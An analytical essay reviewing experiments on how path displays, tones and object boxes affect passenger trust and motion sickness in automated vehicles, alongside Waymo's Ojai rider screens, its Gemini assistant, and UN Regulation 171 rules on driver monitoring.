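In *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He (2025) gave sixteen people who had never been in an automated vehicle two rides in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, at least three days apart. Each ride covered the same 15-kilometre loop and lasted about 30 minutes. The taxi drove itself, with no hidden human driver, and an experimenter sat next to the participant in the second row.

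A screen on the headrest showed the taxi's planned path, which changed with the traffic. It also showed the road users, traffic lights and lane markings the taxi had detected. The researchers covered this information on one of the two rides. Half the participants had the cover on their first ride and half on their second, so any benefit of a second ride would not favour either condition.

Participants answered six questions about trust before and after each ride, on a seven-point scale. They also rated how consistent and predictable the car seemed, which the researchers call perceived transparency. The display made no significant difference to how much trust (p = 0.3) or perceived transparency (p = 0.2) changed during a ride. Perceived transparency rose by 1.46 points on average over a ride, so participants felt better able to predict the car by the end, whether or not they could see its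 plan.

Xie and colleagues conclude that operators may consider the path display optional for trust and perceived transparency. This conclusion is too strong, because 16 people are too few to rule out a useful effect. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the study could detect. Trust rose by 0.55 points on the first ride, with a t value of 4.65, which implies a standard error of about 0.12. The difference between two such gains would have a standard error of about 0.17. A study of 16 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about three times its standard error, which here is half a point.

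For the taxi study to detect an effect, the display would therefore have needed to add almost as much trust as the whole first ride did. The rise in trust in the 2023 Ulm video experiment would be about 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, which the taxi study could easily have missed. The taxi study would probably have detected a rise of around one point, like the one Lindemann and colleagues found with a fuller display in their simulator.

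Participants also had little reason to look at the path. They watched documentaries on a screen in the car, and the path appeared only at its edge. Their pay depended on answering questions about the documentaries correctly, and the experimenter reminded them to keep watching if their attention wandered outside. They answered 75% of the questions correctly both with and without the path, as one would expect if they mostly ignored it, but the article reports no eye tracking that could confirm this.

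Passengers might plausibly watch a video in a taxi, so the result is relevant to people who are busy with something else, but it is weaker evidence about people who look around, such as nervous riders wondering why the car has stopped. In the Delft typing experiment, a silent picture did not clearly raise trust either, but the same picture with a beep did.

The participants were 18 to 32 years old and mostly students. Xie and colleagues suggest they may already have understood the technology well, which would leave less room for improvement. All the rides were smooth, so there was little for a display to explain. The cover hid both the detected traffic and the path, and the two could have had opposite effects, as some graphics did in the 2022 Ulm experiment.

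A display might matter most on a first ride, while people are still forming an opinion of the car. The statistical model did not specifically test whether the path increased the gain in trust on the first ride. Such a test would compare eight people who saw the path on their first ride with eight who didn't, and would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

### Motion sickness

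Passengers get carsick more easily than drivers, probably because they are less able to anticipate the vehicle's movements. A path display could help by showing the next bend. To test this, Xie and colleagues chose people prone to motion sickness. Participants filled in a symptom questionnaire before and after each ride, and rated their sickness aloud every minute.

Participants' overall symptom score rose by a median of 2.1 points with the display and 6.9 points without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4), and the minute-by-minute ratings showed no effect either (p = 0.9). Stomach symptoms rose significantly only without the display, which Xie and colleagues take as a hint of a benefit. But the two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.4), so this is weak evidence.

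The path may have shown the wrong kind of movement. It showed when the taxi would turn or change lanes, which it did gently, but not when it would brake or accelerate. Xie and colleagues suggest using colour to show acceleration, and adding sound or vibration to reach passengers who are watching a video.

Some displays may make passengers nauseous. In Flohr's study, passengers reported nausea more often with boxes drawn over a live video of the road than with a simple status bar (p = 0.019). The boxes were not clearly worse than a version with neither boxes nor object counts (p = 0.14). Four of the 30 passengers described symptoms, and three of them blamed watching any screen during the ride.

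### What a first ride does to trust

Riding had the clearest effect on trust in the taxi study. The table shows average trust at each later point, compared with trust before the first ride.

| When participants rated their trust | Change on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| After the first ride | +0.55 |
| Before the second ride, at least three days later | +0.38 |
| After the second ride | +0.59 |

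Most of the gain lasted until the second ride, which added little more. The article reports F = 0.08 and p = 0.04 for this difference between rides. These figures are incompatible, but F = 5.08 would fit, so the reported F is probably missing a digit.

The higher trust was partly justified, since participants had seen the car handle half an hour of city traffic. However, the rides took place on weekdays outside peak hours, and two of the six trust questions asked whether participants would avoid automated vehicles in complex traffic or terrible weather. If those answers improved too, participants were extending their trust to conditions they had not experienced, but the article does not report the questions separately.

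Trials with slow automated pods also suggest that repeated rides build trust. Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style*, found that trust rose over successive trips with every driving style they tested. In the trials described in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, people who took eight four-minute trips reported higher trust than people who took fewer, longer ones, so the number of trips seemed to matter more than their length. A near miss could undo the gain in trust, and its effect depended on whether it happened on the first trip or the fifth.

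Researchers who measure trust before a ride and again after a ride with a display can mistake the effect of the ride for the effect of the display. This problem affects *The influence of system transparency on trust* (Oliveira, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Its 25 participants rode in a low-speed pod in an indoor arena and tried four interfaces. The simplest tracked the journey, and the most elaborate covered the windscreen with augmented-reality graphics that highlighted hazards and showed the pod's planned path.

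Participants clearly preferred the augmented-reality windscreen and an animated picture of the surroundings. They trusted the pod with these two interfaces significantly more than they had before the trial. A fairer test would compare trust after a ride with the windscreen graphics to trust after an identical ride with only the journey tracker, but the abstract reports no such comparison.

Xie and colleagues call this a Wizard-of-Oz study, but its abstract describes a fully automated vehicle. If the pod did drive itself, a hidden driver cannot explain why its results look more favourable than the taxi's.

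The preference for fuller displays is consistent with an earlier study by the same team, *Evaluating How Interfaces Influence the User Interaction with Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Oliveira, Luton and colleagues, 2018), in which riders wanted to monitor the vehicle's state and see a route map. In the 2020 study, however, some participants doubted they would always want to see so much information, and some felt sick with the more engaging displays.

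### Tones and pictures on a test track

Basantis (2019), in *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle “Intentions”*, compared sound with pictures in a converted Cadillac at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The thesis comes from the same project as Miller and colleagues' study, which tested all four combinations of sound and picture. The sounds were tones, not spoken announcements, and signalled events such as braking, accelerating or detecting a hazard. Screens behind the front seats showed the planned path, pedestrians and roadworks.

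Thirty-seven people aged 25 to 38 rode in the back seat, usually in pairs, at up to 35 mph. The driver's seat was empty. A researcher posing as another participant sat in the front passenger seat with a hidden brake pedal in case the prototype malfunctioned, which it sometimes did. Software drove the car along a programmed route using satellite positioning, but it could not detect anything around the car. The researchers scripted the tones and pictures to match staged events.

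Each person experienced only one version. Seven people without cues received extra information about the car's limitations, and Basantis excluded them from the main comparison. That comparison included eight people with no cues, eight with tones, eight with the picture and six with both.

In the simpler of two analyses, trust was higher with tones than with the picture (p = 0.002). Trust was lowest with the picture, even lower than with no cues. But this analysis treated every rating as independent, although each person gave several. If five ratings from one person correlate at 0.6, they carry as much information as about 1.5 independent ratings (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6)). Forty ratings from eight people would then carry only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

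In a stricter analysis that accounted for each person's repeated ratings, the driving scenario affected trust, but the cues had no significant effect. Between the first drive, which had no cues, and the fifth, trust rose for five of the eight people with tones and one of the eight with the picture. This difference was also not significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.12).

The comparison may have favored the tones, because the picture made the car's driving errors easy to see. The car followed programmed coordinates and sometimes drifted over lane markings. People who had the picture, with or without tones, made 18 comments about poor driving, while people who had only tones made none. Those with the picture also complained that the screen lagged behind the car or showed things in the wrong place. Lower trust was a sensible response to a car that drifted out of its lane, so the picture may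 have made trust more accurate. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because it did not compare the prototype with a car that drove well.

Some ratings probably reflected how much people liked the tones overall. They thought the tones communicated the planned path better than the picture did (p = 0.04), although the picture showed the path and no tone indicated a turn.

Information given before the ride may also have affected trust. The seven people who received extra information were told that the car would not follow the lane lines exactly and that its steering was noisy. They reported more trust than the other group without cues (p = 0.003, in the simpler analysis). Warning people about a fault may make it less worrying when it happens, but the researchers had also stressed to this group that the track was closed, which could have reassured them just as much.

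### Boxes in city traffic

Flohr's Wizard-of-Oz experiment took place on ordinary city streets. *Prototyping Autonomous Vehicle Windshields with AR and Real-Time Object Detection Visualization* (Flohr, Valiyaveettil and colleagues, 2023) also reports it. Thirty people aged 20 to 70 rode in a minivan for about ten minutes with each of three displays. A 43-inch television in front of them showed live video of the road and stood in for a future windshield.

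The first version showed only "System: OK". The second added a count of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic signs that the software had detected, and the third also drew boxes around them. None showed a planned path. The software ran live and made some errors, but these errors could not affect the driving because a person was steering.

The boxes made the system seem more understandable and predictable, and more useful, than the first version did. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations. Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.17). The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect with 84% probability, so this result is better evidence against a large increase in trust than the taxi study's. Some passengers said they felt safe because of the relaxed driving, which was the same with every display.

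In Flohr's study, the boxes improved understanding but not trust, and no version showed a path. The study also could not show whether trust was appropriate, because the same careful driver was at the wheel throughout. Its results therefore do not support the summary by Colley and colleagues, who describe this study and another in a real vehicle as confirming that displays of detected objects and planned paths are important for "maintaining appropriate levels of trust".

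### Why the results seem to disagree

| Study | Setting and driver | Sample | Cue | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (2025) | Commercial taxi on public roads, driven by software | 16 | Path and detected traffic, or a covered screen | No clear effect |
| Oliveira and colleagues (2020) | Automated pod in an indoor arena | 25 | Four interfaces, from a journey tracker to an augmented-reality windscreen | Higher than before the trial with two of the four |
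| Basantis (2019) | Car on a test track, following a programmed route | 37, of whom 30 were in the main comparison | Tones, picture, both or neither | Tones above picture in the simpler analysis, no clear effect in the stricter one |
| Flohr (2023) | Minivan in city traffic, driven by a person | 30 | Boxes, counts or neither | No clear effect |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The pod study found higher trust after a ride than before it, while the taxi and minivan studies compared rides with different displays and found no significant difference in trust. In the taxi study, trust was also higher after the first ride than before it. None of the four studies provides strong evidence that a ride with a path display raises trust more than the same ride without one.

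If the pod and taxi results really differ, attention could explain part of the difference. The pod's graphics covered the windscreen, while the taxi's path display was easy to ignore. A direct test would put both displays in the same vehicle and leave half the passengers free to look around.

People also had different reasons to want information in each vehicle. Riders may have more questions about an unfamiliar pod in an arena than about a taxi that already carries paying customers, and the Cadillac's wandering made its picture look wrong. But the studies did not vary these factors separately, and each used its own trust questions, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

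### A collision that the cues did not announce

Only Basantis tested what passengers do when a moving vehicle fails. On the sixth and last drive, the car drove into an inflatable pedestrian at about 10 mph. On earlier drives it had stopped for the same figure, and the cues had announced it. This time no tone sounded and nothing appeared on the screen. Passengers could press a button to bring the car to a gradual stop, and the researchers had told them to do so if they felt uncomfortable or the car seemed to be malfunctioning.

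One of the 37 passengers pressed the button. This suggests that few passengers would intervene, and it is more direct evidence than the hypothetical answers from visitors to Fröhlich and colleagues' parked minibus. However, comments after the session suggested that some passengers had thought the button was for emergencies inside the car, such as someone falling ill. The passengers also knew they were in an experiment and could see that the pedestrian was a balloon.

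Trust fell sharply after the collision, but many passengers showed no sign of noticing the failure beforehand. Among the 17 people with usable video, five of the six who had only the visual display did not react before the impact. Several people with a screen were looking at it for most of that time. Basantis suggests that they relied on the screen too much or that it distracted them.

That is a real possibility, but three of the five people without any cues did not react either. Only three people on video had tones alone, including the one who pressed the button, which is too few to show that sound keeps passengers more alert.

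## What cars in public use show and say

Commercial robotaxis and cars with driver-assistance systems carry far more people than any experiment, in real traffic. But companies choose which cues to offer, and occupants can switch some of them off, so describing these cues is easier than measuring their effects.

Waymo redesigned its rider screens in 2026 for the Ojai, a robotaxi that the carmaker Zeekr builds in China. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public rides in May. The cabin has three large screens. When someone rides alone in the right rear seat, their screen shows the full controls, and the other two may show a simplified trip status or a media player, according to Waymo's July post *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). 9to5Google (2026) reports that ride information stays in view and that the controls are larger than on Waymo's Jaguar cars. Carscoops'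 *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi* reports that the Jaguars do not get the update.

The July post describes trip status, music and cabin controls but does not mention a path display, so it is unclear whether the new screens show the green line that Google Design described. The commercial taxi in Xie and colleagues' Guangzhou experiment did show passengers its path.

Ojai riders can also turn on Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows very little trip information. Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, calls it "Zen mode". The dim screen does not make the ride less safe, but a rider who can see only an arrival time cannot tell whether a car stopped in the middle of a street is waiting for a pedestrian or has a fault. A screen that stayed dim in ordinary driving and lit up with a short reason during a long stop would avoid this, but Waymo does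 not describe such a feature.

### An assistant without the driving plan

The Ojai has a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model. After pressing an icon, a rider can use it to change the temperature, find a coffee shop, learn how Waymo works or request that the car pull over. Waymo says the assistant has no other control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes it as entirely independent of the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car.

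A transparency cue has to change with what the car detects, plans or does. Suppose a taxi is waiting to turn left, and its passenger thinks it is equally likely to go or keep waiting. A "turning now" announcement linked to the planner plays 95% of the time when the car is about to go and 5% of the time when it is about to wait. After hearing it, the passenger should put the probability of a turn at 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 95%.

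An assistant without driving data might say the same words. It cannot distinguish the two cases, so it is equally likely to say them in both. If it says them 60% of the time, the probability of a turn is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30), which is still 50%. The passenger has learned nothing about the turn, even if the sentence turns out to be true.

The assistant can still teach riders how the car behaves in general. It might explain that the taxi stops for people near a crosswalk, which Lee and See would call information about process. This could help a rider make sense of a stop. But the explanation would be the same if the car had stopped for a shadow, so it would not help the rider tell a correct stop from a mistaken one.

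A friendly voice could even make trust less accurate. *Waymo is testing Gemini as an in-car AI assistant in its robotaxis* describes instructions found in a test version, which told the assistant to help riders in a "safe, reassuring, and unobtrusive manner". Reassurance that does not depend on how well the car is driving would raise trust by the same amount whether the car is right or wrong, like cue A in the earlier example. This is a prediction, and the instructions used in public service may differ.

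Keeping the assistant separate from the driving software also has an advantage. An assistant with driving data could still invent a reason, and some of the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested produced written decisions that did not match their trajectories. A safer design would let the assistant read a few fixed planner states, such as "yielding to pedestrian", and repeat them without adding a cause. The assistant would not need any control over the car to do this. When no state was available, it should say that it does not know why the car has stopped.

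Passengers cannot steer or brake, but they can decide whether to ask the car to pull over. They need information to decide well, since leaving a taxi that has stopped for a good reason may be less safe than waiting. The pull-over request is little use in a sudden emergency, because the car first has to find somewhere to stop.

### Asleep in the back or at the wheel

Some robotaxi passengers fall asleep and don't see the car's displays. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, report that Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. Remote staff try to wake a rider through the car's speakers and check the cabin cameras. If the rider does not respond, company rules often require a call to 911. One man in Los Angeles woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute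 trip had ended.

These calls burden emergency services, but they are weak evidence about trust. People also fall asleep in ordinary taxis, and some of these riders were probably drunk or exhausted. The count leaves out anyone who woke unaided or answered the remote staff, and calculating a rate would require the number of rides.

Even a passenger who sleeps because they trust the taxi is not necessarily overtrusting it, since the car did not need their help during the trip. The problem came when the passenger had to get out. An arrival alarm with sound, light and vibration might have helped, but a path display would not have.

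A Level 2 car depends on its driver to supervise it, which a sleeping driver can't do. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), limits how long a car travelling faster than 10 km/h can take to respond when its driver looks away. The table adds the distance a car travels in that time at a constant 100 km/h.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the system must do | Distance travelled |
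|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request that the driver look up | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Instruct the driver to take control | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 500 m |

A carmaker may use shorter times or skip to a later step, but the car can still travel half a kilometre before it starts to stop, and well before that it may reach a hazard it has not detected. The warnings limit how long a driver can be inattentive, but the driver still has to watch the road.

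Eye monitoring also misses some inattention. According to the regulation's introduction, it cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about driving. A driver who stares ahead while thinking about work may get no warning. Windshield graphics could make inattention harder to detect, because eye trackers can mistake looking at the graphics for looking at the road.

A later version of the regulation permits systems that omit requests to put hands on the wheel. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) limits this to highways, at up to 130 km/h. While these requests are off, the driver may look away for up to 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h. This limit falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, and is about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car covers 126 metres before the system has to respond to the driver looking away.

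The proposal also requires a clear indication of whether hands-on requests are off, without encouraging drivers to let go of the wheel. It allows an icon of a steering wheel without hands. Drivers could easily take that icon as an invitation to let go, so carmakers would need to test both whether drivers notice it and how they interpret it.

### What drivers must be told about a manoeuvre

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 does not require a path display. When the system proposes a manoeuvre that the driver must confirm, it has to give a visual notice, but a lane-change arrow could be enough. For other messages, carmakers can choose pictures, sound, vibration or a combination that suits the situation. The provisions on driver information do not explicitly require the system to give a reason for a manoeuvre.

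The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of course that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. The duty to announce manoeuvres therefore does not cover braking within the lane, although unexplained braking can puzzle people, as it did in Tanevska and colleagues' suburban scene.

The rules on reporting problems have a similar gap. A system must tell the driver about failures and limits it has detected and warn of limits it detects ahead, but it cannot report a failure it does not detect. Carmakers must document for the approval authority any declared limit that the system cannot detect, and justify why this does not affect safety. Drivers learn about the system's limits from the manual and other free material, which the authorities cannot ensure they read.

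Two smaller provisions are closer to the cues in the experiments. If the system abandons a lane change, it must give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. The signal matters to a driver who has just heard that the car is about to change lanes, because that message is now wrong. The other provision allows a passenger car to corner with a lateral acceleration above 3 m/s² only if, among other conditions, it displays information about the driving situation ahead. At 80 km/h, a car reaches that limit on a bend with a radius of about 165 metres.

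A car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes stays in its lane if the driver overlooks the message, but one that can start the change itself may move over while the driver still expects it to go straight. The system is not allowed to start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about inattention, which gives some protection. However, a driver can miss an icon without looking away for long enough to trigger that warning.

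A car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres during the 3 seconds' notice in the original regulation. Participants in the Australian photo experiment took longer than 3 seconds on average to judge a dangerous path, so this notice may be too short for a driver to understand an unfamiliar display, check the road and intervene.

### Several versions of the same rules

The requirements depend on the version of Regulation 171 under which a car was approved. The original version mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left their detailed requirements blank. GlobalAutoRegs records a unanimous decision to remove those references, and that decision appears to concern the original version. The 01 series of amendments provides for system-initiated manoeuvres.

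*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, describes a further version, the 02 series, that goes beyond this. The draft would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on it elsewhere, including in cities. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June.

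Some countries questioned these changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before the group added to them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety problems. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that the new permissions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

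Norway's concern is relevant to trust because a car that changes lanes on its own with the driver's hands in their lap feels much like a Level 3 car, although the driver must still supervise it. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. A smooth, well-explained lane change could add to that trust without helping the driver notice when a later one goes wrong.

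Driverless vehicles come under separate rules. The regulation on automated driving systems that UN News reported in June 2026 was not yet in force in early December. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

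*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes a requirement for clear guidance on how these systems work and what their limits are. This guidance could help passengers understand a driverless car before the ride, but a manual or app lesson can't replace an explanation given when the car stops. The first versions of the rules also leave out remote assistance, even though the remote assistant's voice may be the most important announcement of the trip for a sleeping passenger. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance among topics for future work.

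### Why riders' reports are hard to interpret

Investigators can use incident reports to find situations that need better cues. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. But to evaluate a cue, investigators also need to know what the screen showed, what the rider heard and whether the rider was paying attention. A rider frightened by a stop may have had no explanation, a wrong one or a good one that they missed.

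People can also easily mistake a human driver's crash for a failure of the automation. Carscoops describes a crash in early 2026 in which an Ojai left the road and hit several parked vehicles. Some people blamed the automation, but a person had been driving. A path display or announcement could not have revealed the software's plan, because the software was not in control.

Reports of serious crashes also leave out most cases in which a driver misunderstands the car. Regulation 171 counts an event as safety-critical only if a collision triggers airbags or similar protection, or injures someone who needs medical help. If a driver misread a lane-change icon but corrected the steering in time, the event would not count, although such near misses would be the most useful evidence for improving the icon.

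Ratings from riders have a different weakness, because people who distrust robotaxis can choose not to use them. Suppose 70 of 100 riders rate their trust at 8 out of 10 and the other 30 rate it at 4, for an average of 6.8. A new display then lowers everyone's trust by half a point, and the 30 doubtful riders stop using the service. The average among the remaining riders is 7.5, so the company's trust rating rises by 0.7 points even though the display lowered every rider's trust.

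The same problem affects comparisons between settings. Riders who turn on Calm Mode may already trust the car more than those who leave the screen bright, so higher reported trust among them would not show that Calm Mode caused it.

Companies also decide what to publish. Waymo's July post describes features but does not report whether riders understood or trusted the car better with the new screens. Even honestly run tests can mislead if companies publish only the successes. A company that tests ten useless designs, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

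The new screens also arrived with a new vehicle and an assistant, so a comparison of Ojai and Jaguar riders would mix the effects of all three. A comparison of this year's ratings with last year's would also include the effect of any improvement in driving. An operator could avoid much of this mixing by randomly varying one cue among riders in the same vehicle model over the same weeks. To detect a rise in repeat bookings from 50% to 52%, it would need roughly 10,000 riders in each group, which is impractical for a university but feasible for a large taxi service.

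To find out whether a path display or announcement made passengers' trust more accurate, an operator could compare how often passengers asked the car to pull over on rides where its logs recorded a driving error and on rides that went well. A useful cue would increase these requests when the car was making mistakes and reduce them when it had stopped for a good reason. Repeat bookings would show only whether people liked the service enough to return.
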